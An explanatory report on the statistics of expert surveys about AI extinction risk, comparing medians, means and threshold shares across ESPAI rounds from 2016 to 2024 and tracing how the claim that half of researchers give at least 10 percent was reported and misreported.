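# How expert estimates of AI extinction risk are summarised: medians, means and tails

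## What do the median, the mean and the share above 10 percent each measure?

Surveys of AI extinction risk ask AI researchers or professional forecasters how likely it is that AI will wipe out humanity or do something about as bad. There are no past cases from which to calculate this chance, as an insurer can for house fires, so researchers use expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for numerical judgements. The best-known of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round.

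In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers estimated how likely progress in AI was to bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (from here on, extinction or disempowerment). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version, reported that 47 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more. A journalist could truthfully summarise the same answers with any of these three figures. Other respondents were asked about the next 100 years only. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 14.4 percent, and about four in ten answered 10 percent or more.

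Three publications have each used a different one of these measures, and none got the arithmetic wrong. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* used the median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, used the mean of the 100-year variant. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) instead reported that 37.8 to 51.4 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance, the range across several wordings of the question.

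In a one-off survey such as ESPAI, each respondent fills in an online form alone, sees nobody else's reasoning and never receives a score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says the strength of such surveys is that they capture the beliefs of people with direct knowledge of the technology, and their weakness is that answers depend on who is asked and how the questions are worded. By contrast, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on earlier forecasting questions) exchanged arguments and could revise their numbers. Tournament organisers can also score forecasts once the outcomes are known, though this does not help much with human extinction. Surveys and tournaments both produce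 a list of percentages, which someone then has to summarise.

### Eleven invented answers

A small example makes the definitions concrete. Suppose eleven researchers give these answers, in percent. The panel is invented.

0.01, 0.1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 50, 80

The **median** is the middle answer when all answers are sorted from lowest to highest. Here it is the sixth of 11, which is 10 percent. The **mean** is the sum of all answers divided by their number, here 202.11 divided by 11, or 18.4 percent. "Average" can refer to either, which is one reason to avoid the word. The two are also easy to confuse. IFLScience reported that the "mean prediction" in the 2023 survey was 5 percent, but that was the median, and the mean was more than three times as high.

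The **quartiles** cut the ordered list into four equal parts. The panel's first quartile is 1 percent (the third answer from the bottom) and its third quartile is 25 percent (the third from the top), so the middle half of the panel lies between 1 and 25 percent. Textbooks differ on how to calculate quartiles, and another common rule would put the third quartile at 22.5 percent, but the difference hardly matters with a thousand answers. The highest and lowest answers form the upper and lower tails of the distribution.

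The invented panel resembles real survey results. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, the quartiles were 1, 10 and 25 percent, as Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on that round, gives a mean of 18.3 percent.

A **threshold share** is the percentage of respondents whose answer is at or above a stated value. Six of the eleven respondents (55 percent) give at least 10 percent, four (36 percent) give more than 10 percent, and seven (64 percent) give at most 10 percent. "Most of the panel give at least 10 percent" and "most of the panel give at most 10 percent" are therefore both true, because the two people who answered exactly 10 percent count towards both majorities.

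People who estimate a chance with little to go on tend to pick round numbers, so answers bunch at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent. Statisticians call this **heaping**. Because a great many people can answer exactly 10, the share giving "at least 10 percent" can be much larger than the share giving "more than 10 percent". The preprint by Grace and colleagues describes the same result as the share giving "greater than 10%" in the running text and "10% or higher" in a chart caption. On the invented panel, the first wording would mean 36 percent and the second 55 percent.

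All these figures come from a single curve. For every value *t* from 0 to 100, let *S*(*t*) be the fraction of respondents who answered *t* or more. The curve starts at 1, since everybody answers at least zero, and steps down towards 0 as *t* rises. A threshold share is the height of the curve at one chosen point; for the panel, *S*(10) = 6/11. The median is the point at which the curve drops through one half. The quartiles are the points at which it drops through three quarters and through one quarter. The mean is the area under the whole curve:

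mean = ∫ *S*(*t*) d*t*, taken from *t* = 0 to *t* = 100

For the panel, the area is again 18.4. The median and the threshold share are each a single point on the curve, so a writer can restate one as the other. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* did this with the 2023 median when it reported that half of respondents gave 5 percent or more. AI Impacts reported two points, the median of 5 percent or more and the "third to a half" of participants at 10 percent or more. These points don't determine the mean, which depends on the entire curve, including the stretch between 50 and 100 percent where few answers fall.

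### What moves each figure

Small changes to the panel bring out the differences. Each row of the table starts again from the original eleven answers.

| Change to the panel | Median | Mean | Give at least 10 | Give more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18.4 | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| One 10 becomes 5 | 5 | 17.9 | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Both 10s become 11 | 11 | 18.6 | 6 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
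| 80 becomes 99 | 10 | 20.1 | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| 0.01 and 0.1 both become 1 | 10 | 18.5 | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |

When one panellist's estimate changes from 10 to 5 percent, the median also falls from 10 to 5, while the mean falls by half a point. The median falls this far because the change is in the middle of the list and no one gave an estimate between 5 and 10. When the most worried panellist's estimate rises from 80 to 99 percent, the mean rises by 1.7 points and the median stays at 10. The median would still be 10 if that panellist had said 11.

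The mean depends heavily on the highest answers. The top three (25, 50 and 80) add up to 155 out of the total of 202.11, so three of the eleven people account for 77 percent of the mean. The five lowest answers account for less than 4 percent, and replacing them all with zeros would lower the mean only from 18.4 to 17.7.

The usual headline figures barely reflect how confident the most confident optimists are. As the last row of the table shows, raising both of the very low answers to 1 percent leaves the median and both threshold shares unchanged and adds less than 0.2 points to the mean. Yet an estimate of 1 percent is one hundred times an estimate of 0.01 percent, and in most discussions of catastrophic risk that would count as a serious disagreement.

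Heaping affects the real survey as it does the panel. In 2023, 47 percent of the 1,321 respondents to the main question gave at least 10 percent. If about forty more had chosen 10 instead of 5, that share would have reached half and the median would have doubled from 5 to 10, while the mean would have risen by only about 0.15 points. Portfolio reports a median of 10 and a mean of 18.3 for the same question in the next round, in 2024. The median had doubled in a year, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points, from 16.2, which suggests a smaller change in how worried researchers were. The size of the median's jump owes much to where people like to round, but the rise is not just an accident of rounding, since all the figures moved in the same direction.

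### Skew, and the scale it depends on

In the panel, as in every ESPAI round, the mean is higher than the median. Most answers are low, and a few much higher ones pull the mean up. Such a distribution is called **right-skewed** because it has a long tail to the right on a chart.

Answers about dates show why a mean can be higher than the median. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts by what year they saw a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. As they explain, respondents could not choose a year before the present but could choose any year up to 5000. Very late answers therefore raised the mean, with no equally early answers to offset them.

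The gap between the mean and the median depends on where the answers lie between 0 and 100 percent and how much they differ. If most answers lie near zero, there is room for outliers above and hardly any below, so the mean exceeds the median. The 2023 answers had a mean of 16.2 percent and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 23 points. Nobody can be more than 16.2 points below that mean, so a spread this wide has to come largely from people far above it. When answers lie near the middle of the scale, there is room on either side and the gap can vanish. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event, their median was in the band from 40 to 60 percent and their mean was 50.5 percent, so it makes little difference which of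 the two a newspaper prints. In a group of convinced pessimists, with most answers around 90 percent and a few near zero, the mean would lie below the median.

Some commentators call such answers "heavy-tailed", which is less exact. Statisticians use the term for quantities whose extreme values thin out so slowly that a single case can outweigh the rest of the sample, as one billionaire outweighs a town of wage earners. The most extreme distributions of this type have no stable mean. Fortunes have no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. One respondent among 1,321 can therefore shift the mean by at most 0.08 points, and about thirteen people would have to switch from 0 to 100 percent to raise it by one point. A sizeable minority keeps the ESPAI mean high, and the common suspicion that one or two cranks have inflated it is mistaken. Portfolio gives the share at 25 percent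 or more as 26 percent in 2024, across three versions of the question. That group may still be wrong, but it alone must contribute at least 6.5 points of the combined mean of 18.2.

The panel's answers are right-skewed only on the ordinary percentage scale, where the highest is 70 points above the median and the lowest is about 10 points below. People who work with very small risks often plot probabilities on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so 0.1 is as far from 1 as 1 is from 10. On that scale, the long tail is on the left. The highest answer is 8 times the median, slightly less than one tenfold step up, while the lowest is a thousandth of the median, three tenfold steps down. The outliers are then the people who said 0.01 and 0.1, while the one who said 80 is close to the rest of the panel.

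If one takes the mean of the logarithms and converts it back into a percentage, the panel's mean falls from 18.4 percent to 3.5 percent, below the median. The median is 10 percent on either scale because taking logarithms does not change the order of the answers. Quartiles and threshold shares stay the same for the same reason. Zero has no logarithm, so anyone who uses a logarithmic scale has to decide how to treat respondents who answered 0, and that decision can change the result a lot.

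The same expert estimates can look different on a logarithmic scale and an ordinary one, and neither scale is the correct one. Hanania found that the estimates in a 2022 chart, which ran from 0.1 to 100 percent, were spread about evenly over the whole range "if you use a log scale". On an ordinary scale, such a spread would look like a large pile near zero with a thin trail to the right. A reader would probably conclude from the ordinary scale that most experts see little danger and a few are alarmed, but from the log scale that experts disagree about the order of magnitude.

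### Describing opinion and estimating risk

People want a summary figure either to describe what AI researchers believe or to estimate the risk itself. Gizmodo confused the two in its headline by presenting the respondents' median belief as "a 5% chance".

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of average opinion. With a standard deviation of 23 points and 1,321 answers, the standard error of the 2023 mean (the uncertainty that comes from having asked only some of the people concerned) is 23 divided by the square root of 1,321, or about 0.6 points. If the respondents were a random draw from the field, an assumption this report returns to later, the mean for the whole field would very likely lie within about 1.2 points of 16.2 percent. That interval would accurately describe what researchers think, but it would be just as narrow if the true risk were 0.1 percent or 60 percent. Grace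 and colleagues caution that the band of uncertainty on their chart of predicted dates was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because they had more respondents, not because individual predictions had converged.

Each figure is an incomplete description of the panel's estimates. If all eleven panellists had agreed on exactly 10 percent, the median would be the same. The share at 10 percent or more would rise from 55 percent to 100, but a threshold share reflects such differences only at the threshold somebody chose. The mean is 18.4 percent, which no panellist gave as an estimate, and seven of the eleven gave lower ones. No single number can convey the extent of disagreement. Hanania, looking at the quartiles of the 2024 survey, reasonably took the spread itself to be the finding, because it means that "the field can't agree on anything".

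Estimating the risk from these answers requires a further assumption, that they carry information about the world. Grace and colleagues caution that the predictions of AI experts "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". Their respondents are trained in AI research and, as far as anyone knows, have no special skill at forecasting. The answers also differ so much that only a few can be near the truth. But Grace and colleagues also note that in other fields the mean of many noisy guesses has been fairly accurate, and that AI researchers know the technology better than almost anybody.

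The argument from noisy guesses works when errors differ from person to person and cancel out. An error that all respondents share, for instance from reading the same news or from a leading question, stays in the result however many people answer. The right average also depends on the scale on which errors cancel. If people are as likely to guess ten points too high as ten points too low, the mean of the percentages is a sensible estimate. If they are as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low, one should average the logarithms, which lowers the invented panel's estimate from 18.4 to 3.5 percent. One can't tell from the answers alone which assumption is right. Other pooling rules, which are formulas for combining many people's probabilities into one, each rest on a similar assumption.

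The ordinary mean, 18.4 percent, is the probability of catastrophe for a reader who has no idea which of the eleven panellists to trust and is about to adopt the answer of one picked at random. People may dispute whether all eleven deserve equal trust, but the result is still a probability and follows the rules of probability.

The medians for a set of outcomes may not add up to 100 percent, even when each respondent's answers do. ESPAI also asked about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) includes both the means and the medians. The means are 23, 29, 21, 18 and 9 percent, which add up to 100. The medians are 10, 25,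 20, 15 and 5 percent, which add up to 75. Each median accurately describes the middle answer for one outcome, but the five together cannot be a single respondent's forecast because they don't add up to 100.

AI Impacts has not always summarised its survey answers in the same way. For the extinction question, most people quote its median. Its best-known date, a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, comes from a mean. The analysts fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and then took the mean of the curves. Adamczewski (2024) examines both steps in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and points out that both require judgement. The extinction question needs no curve, because each respondent gives one number, but analysts still have to choose a summary. For the 2023 answers, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 16 percent.

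## What have AI researchers answered since 2016?

AI Impacts has asked researchers some form of the extinction question in all four rounds of ESPAI. The published medians are all 5 or 10 percent, while the means range from 9 to about 20 percent. For one question, the mean fell by more than a third between two rounds, but the median stayed at 5 percent.

### How AI Impacts runs the survey

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It counts 352 respondents for 2016 and 738 for 2022, when it contacted a random half of the 2021 authors. For the October 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal and tried to reach every author. They collected about 21,800 names, found e-mail addresses for 20,066 and received 2,778 responses. Because researchers from the added venues might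 hold different views, they compared the NeurIPS and ICML authors with the whole sample and found very similar opinions wherever they checked.

The 2024 round drew on the same six venues. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies. The researchers then removed people they had invited by mistake, almost a quarter of those who replied, which left 1,580. The methods section of the 2023 preprint mentions no such step, so the two rounds may differ slightly in who counts as a respondent.

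To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives each person a randomly chosen part of the questionnaire. In 2023, about half of the respondents received the general question, which asks for the probability that "future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment. A quarter received the control question, which asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. The remaining quarter received the 100-year question, which adds "within the next 100 years" to the general question. The 2022 survey had no 100-year question, and only 311 of the 738 respondents answered either of the other two.

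Nearly all respondents also receive a question, first used in 2016, about five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that anyone who completes the survey therefore gives two separate answers about something like extinction.

Comparisons within a round are fairly reliable because respondents were randomly assigned to questions. Those who received the control question should resemble those who received the general one, so any difference between their answers comes from the wording or from luck. Comparisons between years are less reliable because AI Impacts invited different people each time, and different people chose to reply.

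Respondents typed in a number instead of choosing from a list. Grace and colleagues then cleaned the entries, turning "10%" into 10 and "<20" into 20, and dropped any they could not read as a number. By the same rule, "<1" would become 1. This can hardly affect the mean, but it matters for anyone studying the lowest answers on a logarithmic scale.

### The results by question and year

The table gives all results in percent, except the number of respondents. The standard errors follow from the standard deviations and the numbers of respondents. A dash marks a missing figure.

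| Question | Year | Respondents | Mean | Standard error | Median | Standard deviation | Share at 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7 | 1.8 | 5 | 22.1 | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2 | 0.6 | 5 | 23.0 | 47 |
| General | 2024 | – | 18.3 | – | 10 | – | – |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5 | 2.1 | 10 | 26.2 | – |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4 | 1.0 | 10 | 26.0 | 51 |
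| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 14.4 | 0.9 | 5 | 22.2 | 41 |
| Three versions together | 2024 | 1,489 | 18.2 | – | 10 | – | 51 |
| "Extremely bad" item | 2016 | – | – | – | 5 | – | – |
| "Extremely bad" item | 2022 | 559 | 14 | – | 5 | – | 48 |
| "Extremely bad" item | 2023 | 2,704 | 9 | – | 5 | – | 38 |

In their main text, Grace and colleagues give the 2023 threshold shares for the three direct questions only as a range, from 41.2 to 51.4 percent. The control question has a median of 10, which means at least half of its answers were 10 or more, so its share must be 51.4 percent. The share for the 100-year question is then 41.2 percent.

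The 2024 figures come from press accounts. Portfolio gives the means, the median for the general question and the share at 10 percent or more. The Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from smartmania.cz, gives the median for all 1,489 respondents and a mean of 18 percent. The two accounts agree where they overlap, but neither gives a standard deviation, so any estimate of sampling error for 2024 has to use the standard deviation from 2023.

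### From 2016 to 2023

Only the "extremely bad" item dates back to the first round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent for the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023 the median was 10 percent for an extremely good outcome and 15 percent for a moderately bad one. The other three medians, including the 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome, were the same as in the first round.

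The median estimate for the worst outcome stayed at 5 percent between 2022 and 2023, even though the answers changed by a fairly large amount. The mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents answering at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. In 2023, 57.8 percent of respondents answered at least 5 percent and 38 percent answered at least 10, so about a fifth gave an answer of at least 5 but less than 10. The median stays at 5 as long as the middle answer, when all the answers are put in order, is exactly 5.

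Chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall in the mean. Even if every answer had been either 0 or 100, the widest possible spread, the standard error of the difference between the two years would have been about 1.6 points, and the fall was 5 points. Grace and colleagues' comparison of the old venues with the whole sample suggests that the wider choice of venues does not explain it either. They also report that the probability respondents put on extremely good outcomes fell in the same period. Respondents had moved away from both extremes, so the fall in the mean does not simply show that they became less worried.

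Answers to the direct questions showed no such fall. The mean for the general question went from 15.7 to 16.2 percent, and the mean for the control question went from 20.5 to 19.4 percent. Grace and colleagues correctly call the results very similar across the two years, but the 2022 samples were so small that a modest change could have gone unnoticed. For the general question, the half-point difference has a margin of error of almost 4 points either way. A writer covering the 2023 results could have used the older item to report that researchers' estimates of catastrophe had dropped by more than a third in a year, or the direct questions to report that they had barely changed.

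OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Although this date moved thirteen years closer, their answers about extinction did not noticeably rise.

AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that the result is robust because all four questions "got similar answers", with medians of 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that a single odd wording produced the 5 percent figure. But the medians agree much more closely than the means, which in 2023 ranged from 9 percent for the older question to 19.4 percent for the question about control. Because so many people answer exactly 5 or exactly 10 percent, questions can share a median even when their answers differ considerably.

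No ESPAI round took place between 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues list other teams' surveys of AI experts going back to 2009, including one that Zhang and colleagues carried out in 2019. That survey was separate from ESPAI, so its results cannot simply fill the gap in the table.

### The shape of the answers

Researchers' answers to the general question in 2023 varied widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90 percent ran from 0 to 70 percent. At least one respondent in twenty therefore answered zero, or a figure that rounds to zero, and at least one in twenty answered 70 percent or more.

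The quartiles narrow this down further. Grace and colleagues report that the first and third quartiles are 19 points apart. When most people choose round numbers, the only likely pair with that gap is 1 and 20 percent. If so, no more than a quarter of respondents answered zero, and the middle half answered between 1 and 20 percent. For the control question, the gap is 29 points, which suggests quartiles of 1 and 30 percent. For the 100-year question, it is 19.9 points, which suggests 0.1 and 20 percent. A quarter of those asked the 100-year question apparently put the chance at one in a thousand or lower.

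AI Impacts has published the answers from the 2022 round for download, as *2022 ai expert survey results* notes, and Kauk names a public archive for the 2023 data. The published summaries alone show that the answers bunch strongly on round numbers. The median answer to the general question in 2023 was 5 percent, so at least half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less. Another 47 percent answered 10 percent or more. At most about 3 percent, or some forty of the 1,321 respondents, can therefore have given an answer between 5 and 10 percent.

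The upper tail accounts for much of the 16.2 percent mean. Respondents in the lower half each answered 5 percent or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to it. The upper half therefore contributes at least 13.7 points, which means their own mean was at least 27 percent. The sixty-odd respondents who answered 70 percent or more contribute at least 3.5 points.

The older question, about an "extremely bad" outcome, drew fewer high estimates than the direct questions. In 2023, about one respondent in ten gave that outcome a probability of 25 percent or more. In 2024, 26 percent of those who received one of the direct questions gave an answer that high. These figures come from different years, but the older question also had a lower mean and a lower threshold share within the 2023 round. In 2023, 64 percent of respondents gave both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome a probability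 above zero, so at most 36 percent ruled out the bad one.

Some respondents who gave high estimates still expected AI to go well overall. On the same item, 68.3 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 58.6 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Many respondents seem to think AI could turn out either extremely well or extremely badly, and a single figure for extinction can't distinguish them from people who simply expect the worst.

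Kauk put the general question, word for word, to 241 large language models, the type of system behind chatbots, and compared their answers with the researchers'. The models' median was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Their standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers'. He does not regard these as independent judgements. Of the models' explanations, 18 percent mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and the published polls may well have been in their training data. Someone who asks several chatbots how likely AI is to wipe out humanity will therefore probably get answers near 10 percent and may conclude that experts broadly agree.

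### Why the median doubled between 2023 and 2024

Heaping, the clustering of answers at round numbers, explains most of why the median on the general question doubled while the mean rose only two points. In 2023, hardly anyone answered between 5 and 10 percent, and 47 percent of respondents already answered 10 or more, so a small shift was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

In 2023, 51.4 percent of the 661 respondents to the control question answered 10 percent or more, and the median was 10 percent. If about ten of them had answered 5 percent instead of 10, the median would have fallen below 10 percent, probably to 5. The general question had a median of 5 percent, although the share answering 10 percent or more was only about four percentage points lower.

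In a small sample, chance can determine whether the median is 5 or 10 percent. Suppose that in 2022, as in 2023, 47 percent of all researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more. In a random sample of 149 people, the number who responded in 2022, at least half would still give an answer that high about 23 percent of the time, making the median 10 percent. AI Impacts would then have reported medians of 10 percent in 2022, 5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, even though opinion had not changed between the first two surveys.

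With 1,321 answers, such an accident is much less likely. The 47 percent share has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it is a little more than two standard errors below one half. The median of 5 in 2023 is therefore fairly reliable as a description of the people who were willing to answer. The median of 10 in 2024 is less reliable. Across the three versions, 51 percent of 1,489 people answered 10 percent or more, with a standard error of 1.3 points, so the share in another sample from the same population could easily have been below one half.

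The threshold share is a better guide to the size of the change. Portfolio's 51 percent combines the three versions of the question, so it should be compared with the combined share for 2023. That share is 46.7 percent when each version is weighted by its number of respondents. The increase is therefore about 4 points, with a margin of roughly 3 points either way. Portfolio doesn't give the number of respondents for each version in 2024, but the weighting matters little, since counting the three versions equally in 2023 would have given 46.5 percent.

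The same calculation for the means gives 16.6 percent in 2023 and 18.2 percent in 2024, a rise of about 1.6 points. If answers varied about as much in 2024 as in 2023, the 95 percent interval for this rise is 0.1 to 3.2 points. For the general question alone, the mean rose by 2.1 points, with an interval of about 0 to 4, assuming that half of the respondents received that version again. So the mean probably rose, but the evidence is weaker than a doubled median suggests, and it depends on the two sets of respondents being comparable. AI Impacts received replies from about 15 percent of the people it reached in 2023 and about 10 percent in 2024, and a slightly different mix of volunteers could produce a change of this size.

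Heaping can account for only a small part of the 2.1-point rise in the mean, because moving just enough respondents from 5 to 10 percent to double the median adds less than 0.2 points. The rest could come from one respondent in twenty raising their answer by 40 points, or from everyone at 10 percent or more raising theirs by about 4 points.

Hanania gives quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 percent for the 2024 round. The quartiles for the general question in 2023 were probably 1, 5 and 20 percent. Hanania does not say which version of the question his figures describe. If they describe the general one, the first quartile stayed at 1 percent, which suggests that the less worried researchers had not changed their views much and that the increase came from the middle and upper part of the distribution. The third quartile needs the same caution as the median, because 20 and 25 are also popular round numbers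 and a small shift in answers can move a quartile from one to the other.

Answers to four other questions asked in both rounds offer a check on whether researchers had become much more worried, and none changed by anything close to a factor of two. The share who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority was 70 percent in 2023 and 72 percent in 2024. The share with substantial or extreme concern fell from 86 to 83 percent for false information such as deepfakes, and from 79 to 77 percent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower pace in 2023 and 34 percent in 2024.

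Portfolio reports that the share of respondents who wanted "much slower" AI progress rose from 5 to 9 percent, while the total for all slower options stayed about the same. A minority may have become considerably more alarmed while most of their colleagues' views did not change. That would raise the mean on the extinction question without necessarily moving the median. This is only a guess, because the published summaries do not show whether the people who want much slower progress also gave the highest probabilities.

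Researchers who give extinction a high probability may still worry more about other problems. In 2024, 46 percent had substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly set goals, compared with 83 percent for false information. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open-ended question about their main concern. As Portfolio notes, this does not contradict the ESPAI results. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and still name an existing problem as their main concern.

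## Where does "half of researchers give 10 percent" come from, and how has it been misreported?

The best-known claim about these surveys is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. It is based on 162 people's answers to one question in the summer of 2022. The version that reached a large audience the following spring omitted part of the question and put the number of researchers at more than 700. Later rounds of ESPAI support the claim for some questions but not others.

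### The 2022 results

Grace (2022) announced the first results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* on 4 August, the day after the survey closed. On the older question about long-run outcomes, 48 percent of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and 25 percent gave it no chance. Grace had come to think "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so she had added two questions that explicitly mention extinction. Of these, the general one had a median answer of 5 percent, and the one about human inability to control future AI systems had a median of 10 percent.

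She called the second median "weirdly more" than the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. She suggested that chance might explain the result, since different people had received the two questions and the middle answer was close to the divide between answers of 5 and 10 percent.

The claim that "half of researchers give 10 percent" restates the median of the control question. That question had 162 answers and a median of 10 percent, so at least 81 people answered 10 percent or more. The general question does not support the claim. It had 149 answers and a median of 5 percent, so at least 75 people answered 5 percent or less and at most 74 can have answered 10 percent or more.

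### How the sentence spread in 2023

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They said that half of AI researchers believed there was a 10 percent or greater chance of humans going extinct because of our inability to control AI. This was close to the control question, but they left out the possibility that humanity survives without any power over its future.

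The television presenter Lester Holt interviewed the two men and told viewers that "nearly half" of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance, according to the transcript posted as *Video Link*. A median of 10 percent means that half or more did. "Nearly half" better fits the 48 percent from the "extremely bad" question, so people may have been treating two different results as one.

The most widely repeated version appeared in the New York Times on 24 March. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote that the survey had covered "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of them put the risk of extinction or comparable disempowerment from future AI at 10 percent or more.

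They described the outcome more carefully than Harris and Raskin had in their talk, because they included disempowerment again, and they got the threshold right. But they no longer mentioned humans being unable to control AI, so their readers would take the figure as an answer about AI in general. AI Impacts had asked a separate question about AI in general, and the median answer to that was 5 percent.

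The description of the respondents is also wrong. AI Impacts contacted people with papers at two machine-learning conferences, many of whom work at universities and have no part in running a leading AI company. Since 738 people answered at least part of the survey, a reader would conclude that more than 350 of them gave at least 10 percent. On the control question, about 81 people did. If the essay's "half" was a rounded 48 percent, the number is about 268, but those people were answering a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example.

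Harari and colleagues linked to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which gives both the median of 5 percent and the 48 percent figure. Few later writers seem to have followed the link. Three weeks after the essay, Stuff (2023), a South African technology site, repeated its sentence and mentioned a survey of "700 AI academics and researchers".

### Does it matter that only 162 people answered?

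The small number of answers to each extinction question matters less than it may seem, because each version went only to a randomly chosen part of the sample. Of those who saw a question in 2023, an average of 96 percent answered it, according to the FAQ by AI Impacts. Some readers wrongly concluded that most respondents had seen the extinction questions and skipped them. That would be a serious problem, because people who find the idea absurd might be the first to skip.

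A small sample is imprecise even when it is random. If exactly half of the 162 gave at least 10 percent, the share among everyone willing to take the survey could plausibly be from 42 to 58 percent. Harari and colleagues could have allowed for this by writing "about half" of a sample of researchers.

The essay's choice of result is harder to defend. AI Impacts asked two random groups of almost equal size different questions about extinction. The median answer was 10 percent in one group and 5 percent in the other. The essay reports only the 10 percent result, although the 5 percent result came from the question closer to what readers would take the sentence to mean.

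The essay opens by comparing the survey result to boarding an airplane when "half the engineers who built it" put the chance of a fatal crash at 10 percent, and many readers will remember the airplane better than the survey. The comparison differs from the survey in several ways. Those engineers all give the same number, whereas the researchers gave 10 percent or more, in some cases much more. Everybody on the plane dies, while the survey question also covers outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered. A flight lasts a few hours, but the question had no time limit. The comparison also leaves out the other half of the engineers. Going by the answers to the "extremely bad" question, one in four of the whole team would have said that the plane could not crash.

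The argument does not depend on which median one uses. Hardly anyone would board a plane if half its engineers put the chance of a crash at 5 percent, so Harari and colleagues could have made the same case with the lower figure. People who dispute the comparison usually question whether an AI researcher's guess about extinction deserves as much trust as an engineer's knowledge of an aircraft.

### When "half" is accurate

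In 2022 the sentence was accurate for the control question, slightly too high for the "extremely bad" question and wrong for the general question. In 2023 the share giving at least 10 percent was 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question, and again only the control question reached half. The repeat with 661 respondents makes it less likely that the 2022 result for that question was a fluke, but anyone who wrote "half" about the 2023 survey was using the highest of four figures. The abstract of the journal version by Grace and colleagues gives the whole range.

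In early 2023, a journalist could have used the "extremely bad" question to write that "nearly half" of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of such an outcome. A year later that share had fallen to 38 percent, so the journalist would have had to write "more than a third".

The 2024 round gives the sentence its best support so far. Across the three direct questions, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 percent. That is about 760 people, compared with the 81 behind the original claim. The figure also combines all three versions of the question, so a writer who cites it isn't picking the most alarming one. Given the sampling error, a careful writer would still say "about half".

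So a sentence that was selective when it became famous is now a fair summary, provided it includes "at least" and "or similarly severe disempowerment". This is partly luck, since Harari and colleagues could not have known in March 2023 how researchers would answer in December 2024.

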